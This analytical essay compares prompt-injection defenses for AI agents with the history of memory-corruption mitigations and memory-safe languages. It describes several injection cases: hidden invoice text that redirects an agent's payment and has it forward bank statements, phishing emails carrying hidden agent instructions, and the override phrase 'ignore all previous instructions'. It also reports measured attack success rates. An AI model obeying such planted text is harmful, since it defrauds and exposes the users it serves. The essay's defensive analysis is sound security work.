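# Raising attacker cost versus eliminating vulnerability classes in defenses for language model agents

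## How memory corruption and prompt injection work

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the text makes the system act for the attacker instead of the user. Memory corruption is a much older problem, in which a bug in an ordinary program lets an attacker read or write memory that the program was not meant to expose. In both cases, input that arrived as data ends up controlling what the computer does. Security researchers have used the history of memory corruption to think about prompt injection.

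That history contains two kinds of defense. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder, less reliable or more expensive to exploit. Class elimination means designing a system so that a stated kind of attack cannot occur, as long as the component that enforces the design is correct. A vulnerability class here is a set of flaws that share one cause and violate one rule that can be written down. Whether defenses for language models divide in the same way depends on how the two attacks work.

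### Overwriting a return address

The textbook case of memory corruption is the stack buffer overflow. *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, a 1996 article by the pseudonymous hacker Aleph One, explains it with a C program of about a dozen lines. One function sets aside a buffer, a block of memory of fixed size, in this case 16 bytes. It then copies text into the buffer with a standard routine that continues until it reaches the zero byte at the end of the text, without checking whether the text fits.

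A buffer overflow does damage by overwriting the memory next to the buffer. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address of the instruction to return to afterwards. This return address sits on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's local variables. On the 32-bit Intel machines that Aleph One used, a four-byte saved pointer followed the buffer, and the four-byte return address came right after it. The buffer had room for 15 characters and a closing zero, so in a longer text, characters 21 to 24 overwrote the return address.

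Aleph One's program copies a long run of the letter A into the buffer. The character code for A is hexadecimal 41, so the return address becomes 0x41414141. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to that address, which is outside the program's memory, and the program crashes. Whoever supplies the text can therefore choose where the processor jumps. Aleph One then filled the buffer with machine instructions that open a command shell and set the return address to the location of the buffer, so that when the function finishes, the processor executes the attacker's instructions.

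The processor works as designed throughout this attack. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, and the processor continues from whatever address it finds in the return slot. The flaw is the missing length check, which lets the program break the rule that it must not write outside the object it is writing to. Attackers can supply their own instructions, or they can overwrite pointers and other values that direct the code already present. Engineers have responded with mitigations, which hinder the later steps of the attack, and with languages such as Rust, which enforce the rule itself in most code.

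### What an agent reads

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces the next one, over and over. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email, a browser, payments or code, to carry out a user's task. The model calls a tool by outputting text that names the tool and its arguments in an agreed format. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the sequence, and the model continues until it produces a final answer.

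Halfway through a task, the sequence holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and whatever the tools have returned. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe all this as a single stream, which developers divide into roles with special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens a tool result. Developers intend the model to give system text more authority than user text and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. But the markers are just more tokens in the same stream, and no separate mechanism stops the text of a tool result from affecting the computation that produces the next tool call. A complete barrier would also stop the agent from using what it reads, which it has to do to complete its task.

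Ye and colleagues also measured how much role markers affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, so the style of the text affected the probe's result more than the markers did.

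Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time when it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but a further experiment makes it more credible that the confusion helps attacks succeed. In chat tests, forged reasoning succeeded 61% of the time when it imitated the model's own style and 10% of the time when it made the same argument in a different style.

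### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, a user types something like "ignore all previous instructions" into a chatbot, and the model disregards its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's software that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

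The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products. For example, a chat assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on the page affected the assistant even when they were invisible to human readers. The paper also lists email as a delivery route, since an attacker can send a message to any address and wait for an assistant to read it.

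Jailbreaking is a related problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider working against the intent of the user. The two attacks share many techniques but have different victims. They also have different remedies, because in indirect prompt injection the system can at least know which text came from its user and which came from elsewhere.

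### The invoice

The running example is an assistant that can read a user's email, send email and make payments from her bank account. The user asks it to pay the invoice that her plumber emailed this morning. The model outputs a call to the email tool, which returns the message. It contains an amount, an account number and a few sentences in white text on a white background. An attacker who broke into the plumber's mailbox added those sentences, which state that the account details are out of date, that the payment must go to a different account, and that the assistant should forward the last three bank statements to a given address for verification.

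The sequence now contains both the user's request and the attacker's sentences. If the model follows the attacker's sentences, its next tokens form a payment call containing the attacker's account number. The payments tool receives a well-formed request with the user's valid credentials and pays. As with the overwritten return address, every component has worked as designed. However, characters 21 to 24 of the long text land on the return address every time, whereas a model's output depends on the wording of everything before it and usually on some randomness, so the same email can fail once and succeed an hour later.

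The attacker could also have changed the visible account number without planting an instruction. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which deceives people too. A defense that neutralized every planted instruction would not stop it, which is a reason to specify exactly what kind of attack a defense is supposed to stop.

The example resembles both a published test and a real campaign. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test environment for agents. In one of its banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill from a text file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, the company Sublime Security observed invoice-fraud emails with hidden instructions for email agents. The invoices were for about $88,000 and went mostly to financial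 controllers. The human reader saw a fake reply chain and a discount about to expire, while the hidden text was written in special Unicode characters in a one-pixel white font. Earlier that month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported similar finds by the security firm Barracuda. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments.

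### Attack success rate, static attacks and adaptive attacks

An injection works only some of the time, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) defines this rate over pairs of one user task and one attacker goal in the same environment. Its banking environment has 16 tasks and nine goals, which give 144 pairs, and its four environments together give 629. After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated bank or mailbox to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Using another language model as the judge would be risky because the injected text might sway the judge too.

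The number means little without a description of the attack. A static attack is a fixed text written without regard to the defense under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the text with knowledge of the defense and revises it after each failure. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes an authorization gateway for agents, reports a static test in which a stock injection text from AgentDojo failed in all 20 banking cases against each of two 2026 models with no added defense. At 95% confidence, 20 failures in 20 cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. More importantly, the test covers only one text, which model developers have been able to train against since 2024.

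Attacks written for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the absolute figures are out of date. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then put more effort into attacking the same model. They developed new attacks for it on some of the user tasks and tested them on others, and the best succeeded in 81% of cases.

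Repeating an attack also raises its chance of success. NIST ran attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over all the attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 25 would have been 1 − (1 − 0.57)²⁵, or practically 1. The lower figure suggests that the goals differed greatly, with attacks for some succeeding sooner or later and attacks for at least one failing almost every time. The average success rate doesn't show which goals were which.

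Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense. They defend this as standard practice in security, going back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, because a test should measure the strength of the defense itself, not the attacker's ignorance or small budget. The assumption is also fairly realistic for a commercial assistant, since an attacker can open an account, send emails to it and see what happens.

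### Who drew the comparison

Researchers compared prompt injection to older security flaws soon after the attack appeared. Greshake and colleagues wrote that processing untrusted retrieved text is analogous to executing arbitrary code. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier grouped prompt injection with buffer overflows and traced the pattern back to the telephone network. In the 1960s, people could make free calls from AT&T pay phones with a 2,600-hertz whistle because control signals traveled on the same line as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it eliminated this class of attack only when a new signaling system moved control to a separate channel.

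In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) explicitly draw the comparison with memory corruption. They argue that a defender cannot win an arms race when there is no clear boundary between code and data and the attacker can build arbitrarily complex constructs. In their words, "LLM inputs are also LLM commands." Their main example is the phrase "ignore all previous instructions," which by their account overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024. They propose leaving the arms race by constructing a different environment, as programmers do when they switch to a memory-safe language.

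This position paper argues from historical cases, mostly about chatbots and direct injection. It makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The structural argument is that without a boundary, some attack always remains. The economic argument is that a defender falls behind when a new attack costs far less than a new defense, and Williams-King and colleagues say that investment in new defensive techniques can rebalance the costs. Someone could accept the structural argument and still think that a sufficiently expensive attack is, for many purposes, as good as none. Williams-King and colleagues recommend carrying over the strict separation of code and data, but offer no design that would achieve it inside a language model.

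Later versions of the comparison are more specific. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) likens prompt injection defenses to the hardware feature that marks memory as non-executable, but adds that, unlike the hardware, the defenses are not a robust enforcement boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) express the parallel mathematically in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. David C agrees that prompt injection resembles older injection flaws but considers the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect an equally complete fix.

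In the invoice example, a filter that catches most planted sentences raises the attacker's cost, because the attacker has to write more drafts. A payments component that accepts only accounts the user has approved herself prevents transfers to any other account, whatever the model outputs, provided that the check is correct and the attacker cannot edit the list. It does not stop the agent from emailing out the bank statements. For each defense now available for agents, the question is therefore whether it only raises the attacker's cost or could remove a class of attack, and exactly what that class is.

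## What memory-corruption mitigations achieved and how they were bypassed

A mitigation leaves the flaw in place, so defining it exactly means specifying what it does change. The survey *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) divides the usual attack on a C program into six steps. First, the attacker makes a pointer (a stored memory address) refer to the wrong place, for example by pushing it past the end of a buffer. Second, the program reads or writes through that pointer. Third, the write changes a code pointer, such as a return address. Fourth, the new value has to be the address of code that serves the attacker. Fifth, the program loads the changed pointer, and sixth, the processor executes the code at that address.

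The program breaks the rule of memory safety in the first two steps. A defense that stops every attack there enforces the rule itself. A mitigation lets the program break the rule, then blocks a later step or makes it unreliable. Two predictions follow. First, attackers will eventually take any other route from the same flaw to their goal that avoids the blocked step. Second, the new route should require more effort than the old one, since otherwise the mitigation achieved nothing. Four mitigations have been in use or under study long enough to test both predictions.

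### Stack canaries

A stack canary is a secret random value that the compiler places between a buffer and the return address. Input that overflows the buffer and reaches the return address has to overwrite the canary first. Before the function returns, the program compares the canary with its original value and stops if they differ, so the changed address never reaches the processor (step 5). Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) report that canaries typically add less than 1% to running time and cause no compatibility problems.

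However, a canary detects only a write that passes over it. If a bug lets the attacker choose where in an array the program writes, the attacker can change the return address without altering the canary. An attacker who can read the canary can also write the same value back. Many code pointers are not return addresses. Szekeres and colleagues list six real exploits from 2011 and 2012, and in every one the attacker took control through an indirect call (a call to an address stored in memory), which canaries do not protect.

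Canaries blocked the simplest attack, the one described in Aleph One's article, in functions that have them. Attackers then needed a more precise bug, an information leak or a different target. Six successful exploits can't show how many other overflows crashed the program because of a canary.

### Non-executable memory

Aleph One's attack also depended on the processor running instructions that had arrived as text. Under the W⊕X ("write xor execute") policy, each page of memory, a block of a few kilobytes, can be writable or executable but not both. The attacker can still fill the buffer with instructions and redirect the processor to them, but the processor will not run them (step 6). Microsoft calls this protection Data Execution Prevention, or DEP. Modern processors enforce it with almost no overhead.

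Attackers responded by using code that was already in the program. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker overwrites a return address so that it leads to a function in the standard C library, which practically every Unix program loads and which contains a function for running shell commands. Return-oriented programming generalizes this by stringing together short fragments of existing code, called gadgets, each ending in an instruction that passes control to the next. According to Szekeres and colleagues, large libraries usually contain enough gadgets for arbitrary computation, and researchers had already automated the construction of such exploits. They argue that no policy can stop an attack at this last step, because a program has to be able to execute its own code.

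The policy also has an exception for browsers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while a page is running and so need memory that is writable at one moment and executable at another.

Whether W⊕X eliminates a class of attack or only mitigates it depends on which class is meant. It eliminates attacks in which the processor executes data supplied by the attacker, provided that the program generates no code of its own and the processor enforces the page permissions. It only mitigates memory corruption, because the overflow remains and attackers can still use it for most of the same purposes.

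With W⊕X, attackers also needed to know the address of the existing code they wanted to reuse. On a system where every copy of a program had the same layout, they could look it up on their own machines.

### Address randomization

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) denies the attacker that knowledge by having the operating system shift a program's stack, libraries and other regions by random amounts when the program starts. The attacker can still overwrite a return address but doesn't know which address to write there (step 4), and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

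ASLR's protection depends on how many positions are possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked PaX, a Linux add-on that combined ASLR with W⊕X, on a 32-bit machine. PaX used 16 random bits to position the libraries, so there were 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible positions. They added an overflow to the Apache web server, modeled on a real one in an Oracle module, and sent repeated requests, each with a different guess at the address of a library function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache replaced it with another that had the same layout. The right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because ASLR had shifted the library as a single block, they could calculate all its other addresses from this one.

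The search takes 32,768 guesses on average. In ten trials it took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. The speed depended on Apache's default setting of 150 simultaneous processes, and the search would have taken longer on a server with fewer.

Choosing a new memory layout after every crash only roughly doubles the expected number of guesses an attacker needs, which is equivalent to adding one bit of randomness. Suppose that *n* bits are unknown, so that there are *N* = 2ⁿ possible layouts. If the layout is fixed, the attacker never repeats a guess, and the right one is equally likely to come at any position from 1 to *N*, so the expected number of guesses is (*N* + 1)/2. If the layout changes after every crash, each guess succeeds with probability 1/*N* regardless of the earlier ones, so the expected number is *N*.

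Each additional bit of randomization doubles the search. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, which would take 2²⁴ times as long to search as 16. At the speed of the 2004 experiment, the search would take about 115 years and generate more than 100 terabytes of network traffic.

Defenders can also watch for crashes, though Shacham and colleagues consider this a weak defense. If the watcher reacts to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can still make nine guesses a minute. If it shuts the server down after a single crash, anyone able to crash the server can take it offline. These objections are fair, but at nine guesses a minute the search takes about two and a half days instead of 216 seconds and leaves tens of thousands of crashes in the logs, which is a real gain for a server with an attentive administrator.

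On 64-bit machines, attackers stopped guessing addresses and began using information leaks, flaws that reveal the contents of memory. All six exploits listed by Szekeres and colleagues defeated both ASLR and DEP by leaking an address and then reusing existing code. Five of the targets, including Firefox and Internet Explorer, ran attacker-supplied scripts that could read the leaked address and build the rest of the exploit at run time. The sixth was the file server ProFTPD, which the attacker caused to send the address back over the network in a status message. In each case the attacker obtained the leak by misusing a memory write, so defeating ASLR took an extra stage but not necessarily a second bug.

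### Control-flow integrity

Canaries protect only return addresses. Control-flow integrity (CFI) extends the protection at step 5 to stored code addresses in general. The original 2005 design analyzes the program in advance to determine where each indirect call, jump or return may go, and the running program checks the destination before each transfer. If an attacker redirects a function pointer to a gadget in the middle of a function, the check fails.

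The set of permitted destinations has to include every destination the program might legitimately use, so an attacker can still redirect execution among them. The original implementation put all functions that the program calls indirectly into one set, so any indirect call could reach any of them. Returns have a similar problem because a function may have hundreds of callers, and static analysis has to permit a return to each of them, although only one is correct at any given moment. A shadow stack solves this for returns by keeping a second copy of the return addresses and checking each return against it.

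Some attacks stay within the permitted set. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) describes whole-function reuse, in which the attacker chains complete functions instead of gadgets. Research suggests that many exploits remain possible this way, especially in C++ programs with many small functions. Other attacks change only data. For example, if a program records in a variable whether the current user is an administrator, an attacker who overwrites that variable gets the administrator's powers while every call and return still goes where the programmer intended. In some programs, attackers can make the existing code perform arbitrary computations by corrupting data alone.

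CFI stops the attacker from jumping to arbitrary code. Gadgets are plentiful in every large library, but the availability of a useful variable or a convenient set of functions depends on the particular program, so the attacker has to study each target more closely and may find nothing suitable.

### Exploits as programs for an unintended machine

All four mitigations fit the first prediction, and Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a theory of why. Developers have in mind a machine that moves between certain states in response to certain inputs, and they write software to try to imitate it on a general-purpose computer. But most possible contents of the computer's memory match neither a state of the intended machine nor a stage between two states. Dullien calls these weird states.

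A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program usually can't detect this and keeps running its ordinary instructions, which generally lead to another weird state. The attacker supplies the input that determines which instructions run, and so is in effect programming a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. To carry out an exploit, the attacker chooses a suitable starting state, gets from there into a weird state, and then supplies inputs that violate a security property of the intended machine. Hijacking control flow is a convenient way to do this, but not the only one.

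Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number. The security property is that an attacker who sends *k* inputs should obtain someone else's secret with probability no greater than *k*/2³², which is no better than guessing. The attacker may flip one bit of the server's memory, once. Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One uses linked lists, in which each entry contains the location of the next. The attacker flips one bit of such a location, which makes the program read one cell too far along. The program then treats one of the attacker's numbers as a password, and when it clears that entry, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker knows.

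The other version keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from beginning to end. A flipped bit can alter a stored password or secret, or it can leave a half-empty row. The program then either overwrites that row or returns zero. None of these outcomes helps the attacker. Both versions had perfect control-flow integrity, but the first was still exploitable.

The theory distinguishes removing unintended states from hiding them. In the table version, the attacker's one bit flip leads to no dangerous state. A memory-safe language blocks the way in, since a program that follows the rule can't enter a weird state through a bad pointer. ASLR only hides the weird states, which remain just as reachable for an attacker who knows the layout, so a single leak undoes the protection of that running copy. To get past the other two defenses, the attacker needs a different way in, such as an error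 in the component that enforces the rule.

Hiding and blocking also differ in how often they make extra work for the attacker. In the conference talk *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) asks whether a mitigation takes the attacker time once or on each exploit. In his view, many mitigations break one particular program for the weird machine, and attackers work around them once for a given target and keep the solution as a library for the next bug. The 2013 survey offers some support, since three of its six exploits leaked an address the same way, by overwriting the stored length of a piece of text so that the program read out too much.

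### Why stronger protections were not adopted

By 2013, researchers had proposed better protections than these. Szekeres and colleagues compared the overhead each would add with the attacks it would still allow. Some of their figures follow.

| Protection | Slowdown (average / maximum) | In general use in 2013 | Main attack left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 0% / 5% | Yes | Direct overwrite |
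| Non-executable data | 0% / 0% | Yes | Code reuse |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% / 0% | Yes | Information leak |
| ASLR including the main program (32-bit) | 10% / 26% | No | Information leak |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% / 25% | No | Use of freed memory, corrupted reads |
| Original CFI | 16% / 45% | No | Returns to any permitted caller |
| Full memory safety added to C (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% / 300% | No | None |

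The figures come from each tool's developers, who used different machines and test programs, so they are rough. Protections that slow programs down by more than about 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, and some in the industry put the limit at 5%. Only the last protection in the table stops every memory corruption exploit, and it more than doubles the running time.

Write Integrity Testing restricts each write to the objects that the instruction could legitimately reach. Its 10% slowdown might have been tolerable, but working out those objects requires analyzing the whole program at once, and real programs load libraries that other people compiled separately. An unmodified library doesn't keep the records the checks rely on, so the checks can raise false alarms and stop a program that is doing nothing wrong. Few vendors will accept that in a product. Szekeres and colleagues say such compatibility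 problems are the main reason neither Write Integrity Testing nor CFI was widely adopted.

The mitigations with the long record of bypasses are the ones whose overhead was low enough for vendors to switch on everywhere, so the record is little evidence of how designs with higher overhead would have fared. Hardware support can also make a mitigation fast enough to deploy widely. In 2004, Shacham and colleagues still reported a significant performance penalty for W⊕X on common Intel-type processors, which had no way to mark a single page as non-executable. By 2013, W⊕X had no measurable overhead. CFI has also gained hardware support, and Intel now builds a shadow stack and a check on indirect jumps into its processors.

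### When the assumptions change

A mitigation blocks one step of an attack and relies on something else to block the others. Jacobs and colleagues call a defense fragile if it tends to fail when assumptions about where it runs, what the attacker can do or what it runs alongside are false or only partly true. They traced 40 representative defenses through a graph of attack steps to find which goals the attacker could still reach.

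CFI, for example, relies on W⊕X to stop the attacker from rewriting the program's code. Graphics processors, which now run most machine-learning work, generally lack W⊕X. An attacker there can replace the instructions without touching a code pointer, and the CFI checks still pass. Every defense against control-flow hijacking in the analysis became fragile under these conditions. Defenses that enforce memory safety were unaffected because they stop the bad write before it corrupts anything.

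The same happens when programmers replace part of a C program with Rust. The C part checks its indirect calls, but the Rust part doesn't, because it is compiled on the assumption that all its pointers are valid. If a bug in the C part corrupts a code pointer that the Rust part later uses, nothing checks the call, so the combination allows an attack that each defense stops on its own.

Some defenses relied on assumptions that were wrong from the start. To reduce runtime overhead, a line of bounds checkers for C checked only writes, assuming that corruption requires a write. But a program that reads out of bounds can load the wrong pointer and act on it, with much the same result. Other researchers randomized code ever more finely, down to individual instructions, but attackers leaked the code and found their gadgets in it. When defenders hid code addresses behind substitute identifiers, attackers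 reused the identifiers. Jacobs and colleagues note that it took over a decade of research to show that randomizing code could not by itself stop code reuse.

Their analysis establishes whether a path exists, but not how hard it is to follow. It can therefore rate a defense as fragile whether the defense leaves one narrow path or ten easy ones. This is enough to test whether a defense eliminates a vulnerability class, since a single path refutes that claim, but it is of little use for judging how much effort a mitigation adds for the attacker.

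### Friction, hiding and hard barriers

Mitigations make attacks harder in roughly three ways. Friction makes an attack tedious. For instance, some compilers remove many of the gadgets from a program, so the attacker has to search longer among the rest. Probabilistic hiding makes the attack depend on a secret, such as a canary or a memory layout, and is stronger when the secret has more possible values and is better protected from leaks. A hard barrier, such as W⊕X against injected code, stops the attack unless the attacker finds a further flaw.

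The groups overlap in practice. Memory tagging, available on recent Arm processors, can serve as hiding or as a barrier, depending on how the software assigns the tags. Each small block of memory carries a four-bit tag, and the hardware checks on every access that the pointer's tag matches. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if the tags are random, a bad pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. If the system instead assigns tags so that neighboring objects always differ, an overflow into the next object fails every time.

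How much these mitigations helped outside the laboratory is hard to establish. They did not stop skilled attackers, who exploited Google's Chrome four times at two hacking contests in 2012, when it was considered one of the most secure browsers. The market for exploits suggests that mitigations still made attacks harder. Dullien notes that people who used to barter exploits now sell them for money, which they could hardly do if exploits were easy to write. However, a high price may reflect what buyers hope to gain from the target as much as the work of getting past its defenses.

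Vendors such as Microsoft also track what share of the vulnerabilities they patch are seen in real attacks. A falling share could mean that mitigations work, but it could equally result from faster patching, more reports of harmless bugs, or attackers getting better at avoiding detection. None of these measures isolates the effect of a single mitigation. That would require comparing similar systems with and without it.

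### What Claude Mythos Preview could and could not exploit

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests that Anthropic ran on one of its own models. The testers placed the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability and, in some cases, to write a working exploit. Tedium doesn't deter a model, so it is a good test of how much protection mitigations provide by making exploitation more tedious.

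Mythos Preview was far better at exploitation than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave both models vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. The research organization Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

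The best evidence for mitigations comes from the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview found a number of bugs there that let an attacker write outside the intended memory, many of which could be triggered from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defenses. They don't report switching the layers off one at a time, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. It also covers only one model in one month, and stronger models have followed.

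The model did succeed from an ordinary user account on the same machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities to gain full control of a Linux system. It needed several because of the defenses. The kernel randomizes its own layout, so a bug that allows a write to any address is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know where anything is. The model therefore used one bug to read an address and another to write to it. In one case it needed a third to read an important data structure. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that this ability to combine partial results into a complete attack was among their greatest concerns.

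In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model by contrast found a 17-year-old stack overflow in the file-sharing server and, with no human help after the initial request, wrote an exploit that gave full control to anyone who could reach the server over the network. Aleph One described this kind of flaw in 1996, and two defenses that should have hindered the exploit were missing. FreeBSD's compiler setting adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also did not randomize its kernel's address, so the attacker needed no address leak. Carlini and colleagues remark that they might have assumed from the source code that canaries made the bug unexploitable. The comparison with Linux is loose because the kernels and bugs differ, but it fits the view that mitigations matter a good deal where they are present.

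The remaining obstacles in FreeBSD mostly added friction. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions for the reused code, but only 200 would fit, so the model divided the work among six requests. A human expert could have done the same with more time and patience, but a model reduces the human effort required. Carlini and colleagues conclude that mitigations which work mainly through friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries," while hard barriers, such as W⊕X and the randomization of the kernel's layout, remain important.

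The second example fits poorly with the rest of their account. Their Linux exploits repeatedly defeated address randomization through leaks, and in one case the leak required no memory bug, because the kernel deliberately disclosed one of its own addresses to ordinary programs. In Dullien's terms, randomization removes no unintended state. It can still count as a hard barrier in the narrow sense that even a patient attacker can't guess the address when there are too many possibilities. The attacker has to find a leak, so the strength of the barrier depends on how rare leaks are. Leaks are harder to find across a network than from a program already running on the machine, which may be partly why the model took over Linux locally and never remotely.

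## What memory-safe languages eliminated and what they left

A memory-safe language prevents a program from violating memory safety, while canaries, address randomization and control-flow integrity act only after a violation has occurred. To count as eliminating a class of flaws, rather than just mitigating it very well, a design must meet three conditions. There must be a stated rule that every flaw in the class violates. Some component must enforce that rule on every path through the program, including paths no tester has tried. Any exceptions to that enforcement must be on a known list that people can check.

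Unless a defense states the rule it enforces, nobody can tell whether a new attack refutes its claim to have eliminated a vulnerability class or falls outside that claim. If the rule isn't enforced on every path, attackers look for an unguarded one, as they did with stack canaries. No real system enforces a rule everywhere, so defenders need a list of the exceptions. Otherwise they have to search the whole program for them, as C programmers had to do for memory errors.

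*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), which describes how Google prevents whole classes of bugs, sets a similar standard. A program is safe with respect to a set of bad behaviors if no possible execution exhibits them, whatever input an attacker supplies. Testing can't establish this because it covers only a sample of executions. The standard applies only to the chosen behaviors, so a program can be safe from buffer overflows and still have any other kind of flaw.

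### How Rust enforces memory safety

Rust allows a program to access an object in memory only while the object exists and only within its bounds. A buffer overflow accesses memory outside those bounds. A use-after-free bug occurs when a program frees a block of memory but keeps a pointer to it, then reads or writes through that pointer when the block may hold something else.

Rust enforces array bounds largely through checks made while the program runs. A C array is little more than the address of its first element, with no record in memory of where it ends. Rust's standard list type, the vector, stores its length along with that address. When a program accesses element *i*, the vector's code first compares *i* with the length and, if the index is too large, stops the program with an error called a panic. A check like this would have stopped Aleph One's program before the run of As reached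 the return address. The programmer's mistake remains, but its consequence is now defined and usually tolerable, although an attacker who can trigger the panic may still be able to take a server offline. The compiler leaves out checks that it can prove unnecessary, and according to Kern the slowdown from the rest is often negligible.

Rust prevents use-after-free through ownership, which Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi (2022), in *Cross-Language Attacks*, call innovative but restrictive. Each value has exactly one owning variable, and the program frees the value when that variable goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any time, the compiler allows either one reference that can change the value or any number that can only read it, and it rejects any program in which a reference could outlive its value. These checks happen before the program runs, so they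 add no running time. However, the compiler also rejects some sensible designs, such as a list in which each element has links from both of its neighbors.

Some code can't follow these rules. An operating system has to write to hardware at fixed addresses, and most large programs call C libraries, which the Rust compiler cannot check. Rust therefore lets programmers use raw pointers, but only inside a block marked with the keyword "unsafe". Even the vector needs one, because after comparing the index with the length it fetches the element from a raw address. The programmer is responsible for following the rules inside these blocks, which anyone can find with a text search, and the compiler enforces the rules everywhere else.

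The exceptions to Rust's safety guarantee extend somewhat beyond the unsafe blocks. Fetching an element from the vector is safe only if the stored length is right. Any function in the same module could set that length wrongly, so reviewers have to read the whole module. The compiler and any C code in the same program must also be correct. Researchers have formally proved that some Rust data structures with unsafe code inside them are safe, but the safety of most unsafe code depends on careful reading.

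### Android's figures

Around 2019, Google began to favor memory-safe languages for new Android code and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2022) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reported fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The 2025 figure covers Google's own code and open-source code in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Vander Stoep published it in November, reasoning that Android's 90-day patch window made the year's data nearly final.

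The absolute number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell along with their share, so the share didn't fall only because other bugs became more common. The cause is less certain, because over the same years Google also introduced a hardened memory allocator, several bug detectors and more automated testing. In its 2022 report, Google warned that correlation need not mean causation, but added that other projects with the same tools saw no such change. Rust accounts for only part of the early decline, since in 2022 it made up 21% of new code in Android's C, C++ and Rust components. Much of the rest of the shift to memory-safe code came from Java and Kotlin.

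Vander Stoep's comparison of bug densities is more striking but needs more careful interpretation. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is a density of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

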